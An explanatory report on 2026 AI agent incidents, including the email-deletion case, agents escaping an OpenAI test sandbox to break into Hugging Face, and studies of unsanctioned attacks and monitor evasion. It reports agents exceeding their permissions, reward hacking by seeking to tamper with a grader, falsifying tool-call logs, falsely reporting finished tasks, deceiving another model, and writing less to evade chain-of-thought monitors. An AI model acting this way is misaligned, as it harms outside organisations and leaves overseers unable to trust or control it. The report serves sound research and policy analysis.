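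Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, was the OpenClaw user in Northeastern University's account who had to run to her computer to stop her agent. She said she had asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and partway through the job the agent lost the instruction and began deleting messages.

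The loss came from the way agents handle long conversations. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, the harness compacts it by having a model summarize the older messages and sending the summary in their place. Suppose the owner's request to wait takes up 15 words at the start of a conversation that now includes 2,000 emails. The summary might record that she wants a tidier inbox and list 300 messages as candidates for deletion, but omit her request to wait. From then on, the model would have a goal, a list and a working delete tool, but it couldn't follow her request because it would no longer receive it.

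A model can also break an instruction that is still in its context. Everything else in the conversation, including the goal, error messages and the model's own earlier plans, also affects its output, and it sometimes takes the forbidden action anyway. Lemkin had repeated his instruction, and there is no public evidence that compaction removed it. Repeating a rule probably makes a model more likely to follow it, but nothing outside the model enforces the rule.

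A permission setting works differently because the harness applies it. When the model requests a deletion, the harness checks the request against a list of actions that need approval and holds it until the owner answers. The list is stored outside the conversation, so compaction cannot remove it. This safeguard still depends on the owner paying attention, and most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study let a dangerous command through. It would have been simpler to let Yue's agent archive messages but not delete them. She would have had nothing to approve and could have reversed any mistake.

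### Agents under deliberate pressure

Shambaugh, Lemkin and Yue each encountered one agent doing one job. *Agents of Chaos* tested what else could go wrong. Its agents had persistent memory, email accounts, file storage, access to the chat service Discord, and the ability to run commands. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks, some making ordinary requests and others trying to cause trouble.

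The study describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. Some used computing resources without limit or made services unavailable. People could impersonate an owner, unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and in one type of failure someone gained partial control of a system. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed it had not. An owner who supervises mainly by reading an agent's blog, as MJ Rathbun's did, would not discover this.

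Email and chat expose an agent to strangers' instructions, as posts did on Moltbook. If the model misjudges who has authority over it, a stranger needs only a convincing message to use every permission the owner granted. A harness that verified who sent each request and gave strangers fewer tools than the owner would remove much of this risk without a better model.

The study shows that these failures can happen with realistic tools, but not how often they happen. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and chose eleven cases to represent what they found. They also report some attempts that the agents resisted. Two weeks of testing with twenty AI experts is a poor guide to how agents would fare over a year with an ordinary owner, who would attract fewer skilled attackers but might leave less safe settings in place for longer.

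### Why 11.3 incidents a day is not a rate of failure

The most widely quoted count of incidents comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The Centre recorded 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute funds the project and that July's total of over 300 incidents was nearly double June's.

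Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre collected the first set of incidents using software that searched X for posts combining terms for AI with terms for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The software kept only posts with an image or a link to a shared conversation, to ensure some record of what the AI had written. After a first screening, it scored each report out of nine for the strength of the evidence. The researchers counted reports that scored five or more as incidents, after merging duplicates. They identified 698 incidents from 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026.

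The researchers define an incident broadly, counting both scheming and behaviour that could be a precursor to it, such as openly acting against a user's wishes. Common Dreams reports that Claude Code told Google's Gemini that a user had a hearing impairment, so that Gemini would transcribe a video it had refused to transcribe. This deception is a different kind of harm from deleting a database. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists only 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Much of the gap between 44 and the Observatory's total comes from differences in how each group searches for cases and which ones it accepts.

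A daily count depends on how many sessions people run, how often a session goes wrong, and how often someone notices the problem and posts it where the Observatory will find it. If people run 10 million agent sessions in June, one in 10,000 goes wrong, and 15% of those failures reach the database, the Observatory records 150 incidents. If people run 20 million sessions in July and nothing else changes, it records 300, even though each session is as safe as before.

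Nobody outside the companies knows the number of sessions, and it has probably grown quickly. Users' willingness to post may also have changed. The window that ended on 7 August includes the weeks after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by OpenAI's agents, when users had more reason to notice and share odd behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues partly addressed this problem in their earlier data. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so increased discussion alone does not easily explain the rise in incidents. But the number of posts about scheming doesn't measure how much people use agents.

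The 698 incidents amount to about 0.4% of the 183,420 posts, but the software had selected those posts because they seemed relevant. The percentage therefore can't be used as the failure rate in ordinary use, which could be far lower. It also excludes failures that nobody posted.

The count could also be much too low. Eastern Eye (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents so far in 2026, most of them posted by software developers, and the Observatory expects to miss many. A developer who sees an agent ignore an instruction may share a screenshot, but an office worker may never find out that an agent misfiled an invoice. The Observatory also looks mainly for agents that defy their users, so its method is badly suited to cases like Shambaugh's, where MJ Rathbun may have done roughly what its owner's file encouraged.

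AI Central's *Profitable Panic* makes the sceptic's case that uneventful use has no news value, so coverage of rare failures distorts the public's picture of the risk. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the Observatory's total as a failure rate, but without the number of sessions, nobody can use the total to show that the rate is low either. Developers can still learn from the collected cases which instructions agents ignore and which safeguards they get around, even without knowing how common each failure is.

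### Who answers for a post that nobody ordered?

In the two deletions, the people who had given the agents access also suffered the loss, so they had a strong reason to change their settings. MJ Rathbun's owner lost nothing when the agent attacked Shambaugh. The owner had used a sandbox to protect their own data but left the agent free to publish claims about other people. People have less reason to supervise an agent when they can gain from its freedom and the harm falls on others.

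The owner set up a system that published text about real people without review, told it not to ask before responding, and left it with instructions to push back. Their best defence is that they did not order the attack, did not read it and had no particular reason to expect it. Shambaugh himself knew of no earlier case of this kind. But an owner can be careless about a type of harm without predicting the exact form it takes.

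Even if everything in the owner's statement is true, the six days after publication are harder to excuse. The owner says that the agent reported the negative reaction and that they replied. From then on, the owner could have read the post, taken it down and stopped the agent.

The agent's GitHub account posted an argument for the other side, that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate who misbehaves, whereas an owner can do little to an autonomous agent except add a note to its instructions. This is wrong, since an owner can remove the agent's access or switch it off. The comparison also supports the opposite conclusion. Employers share responsibility with employees because employees can answer for themselves. An agent cannot pay damages or lose its reputation in any way that matters to it, so only the companies that supplied the model and the software can share the owner's responsibility.

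Those companies have a weaker connection to this case than Replit had to Lemkin's. Replit built the agent, hosted the database and could change both. The model providers behind MJ Rathbun each saw only part of its activity, and OpenClaw is free software that runs on the owner's machine. A provider whose model wrote the attack could reasonably be criticised because the model did not refuse, but the provider did not choose to publish the attack without reading it.

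The owner's legal liability may depend on which version of the story is true. A reader who commented on Shambaugh's first post argued that blackmail requires intent, so an owner who only told an agent to contribute code would probably not be guilty if it blackmailed someone. Negligence fits an unsupervised agent better, because an owner can be negligent without intending harm if they fail to take reasonable care. Courts would still have to decide what reasonable care involves. Requiring owners to read posts about named people before they go online seems modest, and agents could still fix bugs unsupervised.

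None of this helps if nobody can find an agent's owner. Actuarial Review suggests that if agents wrote its articles or sat professional exams, the profession would probably identify and discipline the people behind them. A profession can do that because it knows who its members are, whereas GitHub had only an account name. Shambaugh notes that setting up an OpenClaw agent requires no identification. He wants rules that make owners liable, make agents traceable to their owners, and require platforms to enforce both.

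Traceability has a drawback, because many people contribute to open-source software under pseudonyms for good reasons. A platform could reduce this problem by privately verifying who owns each automated account and disclosing the name only after a serious complaint. Shambaugh had no such system to turn to, so he had to ask on his blog for the agent's owner to come forward, and he still does not know who it was.

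## Have agents gone beyond what they were permitted to do?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past controls meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked the agents to leave the test, and their instructions limited them to a quite different method. The break-in doesn't fit a common reply to worries about AI agents, which is that they have only the freedom people give them. That reply fits the deletions at Replit and in Summer Yue's inbox fairly well, because the owners had told the agents to wait but left them able to delete.

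### The task and the intended isolation

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each task gives an agent a target program and a particular flaw, which it must use to obtain a secret string called a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the instructions allowed only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six unpaid days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

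OpenAI intended to keep each agent in its own sandbox, cut off from the internet and from the other agents. But the agents needed software for their work, so OpenAI let them download it from an internal package store. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, this was meant to avoid direct contact with the outside world. Many of the agents shared the same login.

OpenAI had also turned off the filters that block high-risk hacking in its public models, because a test with them on would not measure everything the model could do. The agents lacked the system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. The safety of the test therefore depended heavily on the sandbox.

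About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist with difficult work and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its hacking filters off.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

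### From a request for help to a break-in

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the days after 7 July. On the evening of 8 July, one agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message in the package store asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. Wijk and colleagues found that by the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

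The agents also organised their work. One assigned jobs to hundreds of others and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Agents developed conventions for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the other agents.

On 10 July, an agent found working logins for Hugging Face that people had accidentally exposed online, and shared them. The next day, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join an attack on the company, and about 700 eventually took part. They ran their own commands on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

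Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. Given their access, the agents could have done much wider damage.

Over 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined the attack. That figure does not describe agents in general, because most of those on the board had gone looking for a way to cheat. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% took part in the discussion. Most of the others probably never came across the board, so their records cannot show whether they would have joined the attack.

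### Why OpenAI noticed so late

OpenAI had seen earlier versions of the same behaviour. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. The login OpenAI had given them also let them write to the store, so they did not have to break in. By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

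On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about agents probing the research network. The staff who responded traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the package store as a message board. They advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded the store, and investigators discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline and fixed the problems it had found. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

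OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or did not understand its significance, when they dealt with the outage. The staff on call had identified the board in June, so this was partly a failure of internal communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the findings as several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

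Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It said an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI began the investigation that connected its models to Hugging Face only after an alarm on 19 July about agents attacking its own infrastructure. It made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.

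By then the attack was over. Most of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators, had stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably shut them down, but could not confirm this. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI could have ended the attack at any time by stopping the test, but nobody there knew it was happening.

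### What the agents were trying to achieve

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flags without solving their tasks. They had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to check their transcripts and fail any flag obtained by the wrong method. So instead of simply submitting the flags, they looked for ways to fool or tamper with the grader. Some hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain information about how it worked.

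Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the grader, its code or access to it, and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified the main motive as understanding the grader for about 60 agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators had little time to check these labels and warn that the two motives were often hard to separate.

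OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. Hugging Face's investigators also thought the agent was looking for benchmark materials and reference answers, but they could see only what it did on their systems. Wijk and colleagues could read what agents had written before acting, which is better evidence of what the agents were trying to do. Either way, the agents were reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. What an agent is trying to do matters for prevention, because removing the answers from the internet would not stop one that is trying to manipulate the grader.

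The agents were also wrong about how OpenAI would mark their work. OpenAI did not use a grader that read their transcripts, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

Transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined in August show that some agents knew they were exceeding their permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. This contradicts some early reports, including a July article in Fortune (2026) which said that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. The article also quoted Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, as saying that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". His point still holds,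 because there is little sign that the agents wanted to cause damage.

A few agents did hold back. One identified the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). The agent that objected had itself found the exposed logins and opened the way into Hugging Face.

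None of the agents reported the attack to a human, though the investigators found between three and six that considered reporting something like it. Some decided this was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. A company could easily provide a reporting channel in every test, but an agent that already regards the attack as acceptable might not use it.

Wijk and colleagues also found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the log of its tool calls. All the cases they found were small trials aimed at deceiving the automated grader rather than human reviewers. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both findings can be true only if those graders and monitors use different records from the ones the investigators read. This needs to be settled because people who review an agent's work afterwards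 rely on an accurate log.

The counts of messages and participants are more reliable than the findings about motive. The investigators had a copy of the message board, and they traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. To interpret the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found instances of it making errors and adopting the perspective of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the investigators' report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

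### What people had supplied

OpenAI gave the agents the goal of breaking into software. It provided enough computing power to run tens of thousands of agents, some for days, and gave some far more reasoning capacity than its customers can buy. It connected them all to one package store, which became their route to each other and to the internet. It chose to switch off the hacking filters. It also unintentionally gave many agents tasks they could not complete.

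Training had made the research model more likely to respond badly to such tasks. In one training exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a test social media site, but the site had no option to set the time. The agent took full control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more common during one training run that contributed to the model. Agents had also received rewards for communicating through improvised channels.

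Mistakes by people outside OpenAI also contributed. The agents got in using flaws in Hugging Face's systems and logins that some of its users had left exposed.

But no person chose Hugging Face as a target, set up the message board, appointed the coordinators or divided up the work. Nobody gave the agents permission to use the exposed logins either. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June knew about an earlier message board, so OpenAI had tolerated some unintended communication. But the staff had not approved an attack on another company, and the agents had no reason to think they had.

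The claim that agents have only the freedom people give them is therefore false if "freedom" means permission. OpenAI gave these agents very little autonomy outside their sandboxes, but they exercised a great deal. The claim is true if "freedom" means opportunity, but that isn't very reassuring, because people can leave opportunities without realizing it. OpenAI did not know about all the gaps in its own systems. An owner who wants to know what her agent might do has to consider every gap in its environment as well as the permissions she chose.

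Defenders of the claim can reply that the test lacked protections that ordinary users have. After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the system prompt and harness from Codex. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level in some cases. The automatic reviewer in Codex would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attack transcript OpenAI tested. If independent researchers confirm these results, a customer's agent is much less likely to compromise outside systems than the agents in the July test were.

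The reduction would still leave some risk when a company runs many agents. If 500 agents out of 20,000 would attack an outside system without the product's safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would leave five. Even a few could matter, because in July a single agent found the logins that hundreds of others then used. The safeguards might also prevent such a group from forming, which would lower the remaining risk further, but OpenAI's experiments do not establish that.

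### Other cases, in testing and training

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In *Is AI slipping beyond human control?*, Tondapu, who runs a software company, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI described unusual conditions, including reduced safeguards, weak boundaries and misconfigured environments. According to Anadolu, Anthropic disclosed the first three in July and traced them to misconfigured tests dating back to April. In one case, a malicious software package made by Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

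Here too, people had provided a hacking task and a connection to live systems, but not permission to enter those organisations. A misconfigured test can mislead an agent about where the exercise ends. If its instructions say that everything within reach is part of the test, an agent that attacks a real company has mistaken that company for a test target. This would be a different failure from the one at Hugging Face in July, where agents wrote that they were outside the scope of their task and carried on. Preventing either would take a better test environment, but preventing an attack like the one in July would also take a model that respects a limit once it has recognised one.

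The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, so about 8% of runs included at least one. This rate is based on a known number of runs, unlike the Loss of Control Observatory's daily total. But it can't be used as a failure rate for everyday use, because customers give agents different tasks under different conditions.

California's attorney general alleges that another OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox on 20 September, this time during training and after the company had strengthened its security, and used an outside chatbot. By IBTimes UK's account of the allegations, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two hours before people intervened. Detection was still much better than in July.

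| Incident | Setting | Protection that was off or faulty | What the agents did without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Training | Agents could write to a shared package store, which also had security flaws | Left messages for each other and reached the internet |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity test | Hacking filters and product safeguards off, flaws in the sandbox | Broke into Hugging Face |
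| Anthropic, four incidents disclosed in 2026 | Cybersecurity tests | Reduced safeguards, weak boundaries or misconfigured environments | Entered outside organisations' systems |
| OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | Training | No automatic stop after detection | Left the sandbox and used an outside chatbot |

One of the most sensitive cases involved a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's agents as having hacked an Australian government website. California alleges that experimental agents, which OpenAI should have contained, gained unauthorised access to government databases that store sensitive health information. This is probably the same case. Access to a database that stores health records does not prove that an agent read or copied them.

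The full number of incidents is in dispute. In *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, Kobie (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had disclosed six more cases and announced plans for a framework for disclosing others. By 26 September, the company had notified more than 100 organisations of what it called "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of those cases public.

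Neither total is the number of successful break-ins, because one incident can affect several organisations and an agent can escape its sandbox without entering anyone else's system. The lawsuit's allegations have not been tested in court. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that California was singling it out for something every major AI lab has identified. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which carries his statement, also mentions that, according to Cohere, a model from Alibaba tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

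The incidents in the table all took place in tests or training run by AI companies. None involved a customer's agent doing ordinary work, so they are poor evidence of how an agent will behave when managing someone's inbox. However, the organisations whose systems the agents entered had not agreed to take part in a test, and an AI company has no right to accept risks on their behalf. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports California's claim that Hugging Face's security team had to spend two weeks repairing the damage.

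### Did the agents go "rogue"?

California's attorney general and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, both call these incidents losses of control. The technology site Techdirt denies that the agents went "rogue", as do Archer and Suhendra (2026) in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay in the magazine Noema. OpenAI prefers the word "misaligned".

Archer and Suhendra see a contradiction in the fear that a highly intelligent system might follow a harmless instruction so literally that it causes a disaster. They argue that a chess program can pursue a fixed goal without reflection because nothing unexpected can happen on a chessboard, but that acting in the real world requires noticing when a plan no longer makes sense. A general intelligence would therefore stop and question an absurd instruction. Language models cannot do this, they say, because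 such models are "plot extenders" that continue whatever story the preceding text has begun. On this view, the break-in shows how limited the models' intelligence is, though they agree that the models still pose risks.

Some of what happened in July fits this description. Agents that read hundreds of messages about an attack usually joined in, much as a character in a story might, though a few questioned whether the attack was ethical or refused to take part. Many agents also kept working on tasks that a sensible person would have abandoned, but they had often recognised that the tasks were impossible and went on because they were still trying to get a passing score.

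Archer and Suhendra could answer that these doubts and refusals were also continuations of a plot. In that case, it is hard to think of any behaviour that would count against their theory, and the theory cannot help anyone predict what an agent will do. Their premise about general intelligence is also doubtful, because understanding what somebody meant does not guarantee caring about it. People often understand that an instruction is pointless or harmful and follow it anyway because they want the reward.

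"Loss of control" is ambiguous in a different way. In a weak sense, people lose control of a system when it acts against their intentions and they are not in a position to stop it. OpenAI was in this situation on 11 July, when, without its knowledge, hundreds of its agents were attacking another company. In a stronger sense, people lose control only if they have no clear way to regain it. OpenAI did not lose control in this sense, since it stopped the test once it had investigated the alarm, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down the work that used that family of research models. Russell is right in the weak sense, and Thickstun, who told Anadolu that these incidents do not put AI beyond human control, is right in the stronger one.

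Whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face were "rogue" depends on what the word means. If it means knowingly exceeding instructions, it fits many of them, at least if writing down a limit and then ignoring it counts as knowing. If it means abandoning the assigned goal for one of their own, it mostly does not fit, because the agents were still trying to pass ExploitGym or to help other agents pass it. The closest they came to adopting a new goal was their willingness to sacrifice their own chances for the group, and OpenAI had trained them to collaborate.

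Russell and Archer could therefore agree on what happened in July and still describe it differently. The wording affects whom people blame. Calling an agent "rogue" can make the company seem like a bystander, a complaint made in the Homeland Security News Wire commentary. "Loss of control" draws attention to whoever should have kept control, which is useful to a prosecutor. "Misaligned" places the fault in the model and makes the incident sound like a research problem that the whole industry shares.

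Other disagreements are factual, and better evidence could settle them. Investigators could establish how many of the alleged 80 incidents reached systems outside OpenAI, and whether the product's safeguards work as well as its preliminary experiments suggest. California accuses the company of withholding documents the state needs. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR, in the same week as the lawsuit. IT Pro reports that the evaluators will have "deep access" to OpenAI's internal models and systems, and METR will examine how the company monitors its largest reinforcement learning run.

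## Does the danger grow with capability or with deployment?

A simple model helps separate the effects of capability and deployment. An agent's expected harm is the number of actions it takes, times the chance that an action is harmful, times the share of harmful actions that nobody catches, times the average damage from each uncaught one.

Suppose an owner lets an agent take 100 actions and checks its work closely. Two percent of its actions are harmful, she misses 10% of those, and each one she misses takes ten hours to repair. A year later she switches to a better agent, and the share of harmful actions falls to 0.5%. She lets it take 2,000 actions and checks so little of its work that she misses 80% of the harmful ones.

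| | Closely checked agent | Trusted agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 100 | 2,000 | 20 times |
| Chance that an action is harmful | 2% | 0.5% | A quarter |
| Share not caught | 10% | 80% | 8 times |
| Cost of each, in hours | 10 | 10 | None |
| Expected harm, in hours | 2 | 80 | 40 times |

The better agent does 40 times the harm because its owner trusts it further. To bring the harm back down to two hours with the same freedom, it would have to make only one error in every 8,000 actions. The owner may still think this is worthwhile, since the agent does 20 times as much and the harm per action has only doubled.

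But she probably doesn't know what trade-off she is making. The first agent made two mistakes, of which she caught 1.8 on average and missed 0.2. The second made ten, of which she caught two and missed eight. She has seen about the same number of mistakes from an agent that does 20 times the work, which looks like a good reason to check it even less.

### How capability changes the other factors

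These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that each factor can change while the others stay fixed. In practice, a more capable agent can change all of them.

Greater capability raises the potential harm, because an agent cannot do damage beyond its skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, then told models to take control of part of it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Giving either Astra model complete freedom would therefore have put that network at much greater risk than giving Sol the same freedom.

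The attack was easier in the test than it would be at most well-defended companies. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The models were also told to break in, so the test measured their ability to do so without showing whether they would try it unasked.

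Some serious harm takes less skill than this. The agent that wiped a Replit customer's database needed only one command. More capable agents can do new kinds of damage, but the permissions an owner grants already determine how severe many existing kinds are.

Better models can also make long jobs cheaper, which encourages people to run more of them. The median successful attack on AISI's network cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. And people tend to give more freedom to agents that do well, as Anthropic's staff seem to have done with Claude Code.

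The share of harmful actions that people catch also depends on capability. Many companies monitor agents by having another model read the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. In one test, telling Astra about such a monitor could make it write much less, which occasionally let it escape detection. Astra can also do harder tasks without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI's monitors read actions as well, and OpenAI expects many severe kinds of misbehaviour to be visible from the actions alone. Most of its evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it instructed or encouraged the model to evade. thezvi's newsletter review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading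 chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

A monitor can also miss harm that a model is not trying to hide. In July 2026, during a test by AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip harmful code into a real software project. It had called the real people it was targeting "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) warn in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that a monitor may accept this kind of false justification. They cite a separate incident in which Anthropic found that its monitor probably would not have flagged the model, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

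Finally, the model treats the risk of each action as independent. That is reasonable for an agent that occasionally misfiles an invoice, but in the attack on Hugging Face, one agent's discovery gave hundreds of others a way in. When agents share information, or make the same mistakes because they run on the same AI model, their harmful actions happen together. The average harm may then look tolerable even though the worst day is far worse than the owner planned for.

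### The same test with different models

To find out how much the model matters, researchers have to keep the setting fixed and change only the model. The July incident came close, because several models faced the same challenge. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to Sol. The difference is large, but without the number of runs for each model, we can't calculate how often each one took unsanctioned actions.

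AISI then built a controlled version. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, wrote 100 scenarios in which a model must solve a hard security challenge after earlier attempts have failed. The instructions name certain systems as targets, but the model also seems to have internet access. Another model simulated the results of the tested model's actions, so no real system was at risk, and the filters that block hacking in OpenAI's products were off. The researchers counted how often a model attacked outside software that nobody had asked it to touch.

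*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, though GPT-5.5 faced only some of the scenarios. On these figures, the most capable of the three models was also the most dangerous.

However, the rates combine willingness with skill. An attack counted only if the model reached its final stage, and some runs ran out of time at an earlier obstacle. Of two equally willing models, the one better at getting past obstacles will have the higher rate. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed that its surroundings were simulated. Souly and colleagues think this explains some of the attacks but still find the behaviour concerning. Mythos 5 had wrongly judged that real people were simulated.

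OpenAI's tests of the same two models gave the opposite result. Except in the last row, OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in its products.

| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a forbidden server while working on extremely hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or refusal of access | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
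| Caused unintended harm in office software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Received a serious misbehaviour flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning that its behaviour is closer to what its developers intend. One explanation for the conflict is that good behaviour in one situation does not always carry over to another. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during training, and Astra may have learned not to tamper with a server inside the test without applying the same restraint to a stranger's code outside it. Astra may also recognise when OpenAI is testing it. In separate tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra mentioned being tested in about half of its runs at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore considers Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way.

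So a more capable model can be safer in an office and more dangerous in a hacking exercise. Capability is a much better predictor of what a model could do than of how often it will overstep. To estimate how often, an owner needs results from a setting similar to her own.

Models sometimes overstep even when they can recognise the consequences. Järviniemi and colleagues took the record of the July incident, added information to it, and let different models continue from just before the attack. They also asked the models directly whether going ahead would hurt anyone. Six of the seven models often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For some of the six, this mismatch was clear only with certain wordings of the question. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was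 being tested. The ability to recognise harm is useful, but a model may not use it while focused on a difficult task.

### The same model under different conditions

Small changes to an agent's instructions can matter as much as a change of model. Souly and colleagues added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often misbehaved. The number of runs with attacks fell from 26 out of 50 to 4 out of 49. This reduction was more than sixfold, while the gap between Astra and Sol was less than fivefold. The comparison is rough, because the gap between the models comes from all the scenarios and the effect of the extra line comes from the ten worst.

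In an earlier round of AISI's testing, described in OpenAI's system card, a clearer ban on using the internet had an even larger effect, cutting attacks from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. The later rates may be higher because AISI made the simulation more realistic after its early testing. The results of both rounds suggest that much of Astra's overreach happened where the instructions left some doubt, but clearer wording didn't eliminate it in either round.

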